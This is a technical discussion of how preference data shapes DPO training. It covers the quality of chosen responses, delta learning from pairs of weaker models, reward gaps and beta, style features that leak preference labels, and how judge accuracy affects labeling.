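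Pairs of poor responses can still teach a policy about good answers if the same differences improve an answer at every level of quality. This holds in the normal example because the log ratio is linear, so its slope is the same at −1 and +1. With real answers, a pair of poor responses about stale bread might contrast a wrong explanation with one about a different food. A policy that never gets the food wrong learns almost nothing from this pair. A pair of good responses might contrast a correct explanation with one that also includes storage advice, and the policy could learn from that difference, even though the gap in reward may be the same for both pairs.

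Pan and colleagues prove that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a good response if the data never includes it. The proof treats each response's log-probability as a separate quantity. In a language model, however, responses share parameters and their probabilities must add up to one, so training on some responses changes the probabilities of others. These indirect changes are hard to control, so it is safer to include the good responses in the data.

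Finite pairs also don't fully determine how the policy should distribute its probability. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) gives the example of a policy that assigns the chosen response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0. This minimizes the DPO loss just as well as giving the chosen response a probability of 1, and the loss doesn't determine where the other 90% goes. If the chosen response is good, training at least tends to support the probability of one good answer.

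A small $\beta$ makes the shortage of data worse. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in these experiments, the gap of 0.5 in the example moves the policy from 0 to +5. About one chosen response in a billion would be that good, so no dataset would contain any. Only the ratio of the gap to $\beta$ matters, so a developer who makes the gap ten times as wide would have to make $\beta$ ten times as large to aim at the same policy. Training in practice stops long before the optimum, but it still moves the policy toward a region where the pairs give no information about what a good answer looks like. The policy that turned nearly every word into a heading shows what can happen when training continues in that direction.

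### Two answers from the same starting model

Delta learning worked in a case where one would expect it to fail, based on the argument for chosen quality. Geng and colleagues trained a policy using Qwen2.5-3B's responses as the chosen ones. The policy's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.2 to 36.1, while Qwen2.5-3B itself scores 17.8. The policy's final score is about the same as the best-over-worst result on UltraFeedback in the experiments above, although the evaluation settings differed.

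Geng and colleagues also tested chosen quality directly by grouping their 21 Qwen2.5 datasets by the model that wrote the chosen responses and taking the best result in each group. Chosen responses from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is much weaker than the policy, gave smaller gains than the rest. Once the model writing the chosen responses was about as good as the policy, using a stronger one hardly helped. By contrast, fine-tuning on the same models' responses helped only when the responses came from a model stronger than the policy, and the gains kept growing as that model got stronger.

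The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if DPO works partly by imitating the chosen response and partly by contrasting it with the rejected one. In Pan and colleagues' work, the success of fine-tuning shows that the best responses were much better than the policy's, so imitation could supply most of the gain. In a preliminary test by Geng and colleagues, imitation did harm. They removed UltraFeedback responses written by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B or better, then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the rest. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered its benchmark average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5, a gain that had to come from the contrast.

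Some of the disagreement also comes from the benchmarks. The large effects of chosen quality are on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge rewards answers in a style it likes, while Geng and colleagues averaged over 11 benchmarks that mostly test knowledge and reasoning. Both groups found diminishing returns from widening the gap. The gaps in datasets A to D may all have been wide enough that widening them further added little, but this is a guess because the two groups measured gaps on different scales.

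Other studies don't settle the dispute:

- When Lee and colleagues improved the chosen model, quality and the gap rose together. In their test of right and wrong answers, making the rejected answer wrong raised science scores by about half a point, and making the chosen answer right raised them by about 0.1. This points away from chosen quality, but both differences are tiny.
- *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports a failure of delta learning in agents that search for information. Training Qwen3-8B to prefer a 7-billion-parameter ZeroSearch model's responses to a 3-billion-parameter one's lowered its F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, by 1.3 points on a set of multi-step questions. The larger model gave more exact answers, so the gap was real on average.
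- Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on the 10% of pairs with the smallest implied reward gap according to another model. On four datasets, this did 0.9 to 1.3 points better on AlpacaEval 2 than a random 10%, and it matched or beat the full dataset.

Qi and colleagues attribute their result to the weight DPO gives each pair, which is larger when the implied reward margin is small. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) uses the same reasoning to argue for pairing good chosen responses with slightly worse rejected ones. But every pair starts with the same weight, so the argument applies only after the policy has learned to separate the pairs with large quality gaps. A small implied reward margin also doesn't necessarily mean a small quality gap.

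*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct challenge to delta learning. The researchers started with a preference dataset that had responses from many models and labels from an AI judge. They then made a second version by regenerating the chosen responses with Qwen3-4B and the rejected ones with Qwen3-0.6B. They trained six policies with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on each version. All six improved on average with the original data. With the single-pair data, three got worse, and the others stayed the same or improved much less. Other model pairs did little better. For OLMo-2-1B, the original data raised the average of four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while single-pair data lowered it by 0.1 on average.

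They attribute this to the shortcut that also appeared in mixed pools, and give a formula for it. If a feature of style appears in a share $p_c$ of the chosen model's responses and $p_r$ of the rejected model's, a classifier that sees only this feature identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

More data doesn't help, because the difference between two fixed models stays the same. Counting features over the whole dataset can also miss the problem. Suppose the chosen model uses a certain layout in 90% of math answers and 10% of chat answers, and the rejected model does the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of math and chat answers, the layout doesn't predict the label overall, but it predicts the label correctly 90% of the time within each type of task. A developer should check for such features separately by task.

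Drawing responses from more models, still without a judge, recovered some of the loss for most of the policies. The larger models wrote better responses in these experiments, so a good chosen response and a real quality gap were not enough when style revealed the label. It is unclear why single pairs worked so well for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Those policies were mostly larger and newer, and the prompts were different.

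### What one strong ranker leaves out

Pan and colleagues used the same strong reward model to rank responses in all of their experiments. The experiments therefore measured what the policy learns from a gap of a given size once a pair is labeled, but not whether a weaker judge could have labeled the pair correctly. The main reason to want a wide gap in later preference rounds is to help such a judge label pairs correctly.

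They defend their choice of ranker with a comparison on one version of UltraFeedback, where the reward model and a prompted language model disagreed about the ranking for 10,000 prompts. The reward model's selections produced the better policy, so it was probably the better ranker, but the disagreement also shows how often changing the judge would change the labels.

A narrow gap could hurt much more with a less accurate judge. Replacing dataset A's rejected responses with better ones lowered the win rate by 1.4 points when the Skywork model labeled the pairs. If the judge were only as accurate as GPT-5 was in Landesberg's data, pairs with small gaps would give less than half the average training push of pairs with large gaps.

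A weak judge also makes it harder to find good chosen responses. In the simple normal model, the highest-scoring of 8 responses is better than the average one by $1.42\,r$ standard deviations of quality, where $r$ is the judge's within-prompt correlation. That is 1.14 standard deviations at $r = 0.8$ and 0.43 at $r = 0.3$. As a policy's responses become more alike, the standard deviation shrinks, so picking the best of them improves the chosen response very little.

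A direct test would be to relabel datasets A to D with a weaker judge and train on them again. The responses already exist, so this would take only four more sets of training runs. The difference in results between A and C would show how much a narrow gap hurts training when some labels are wrong.
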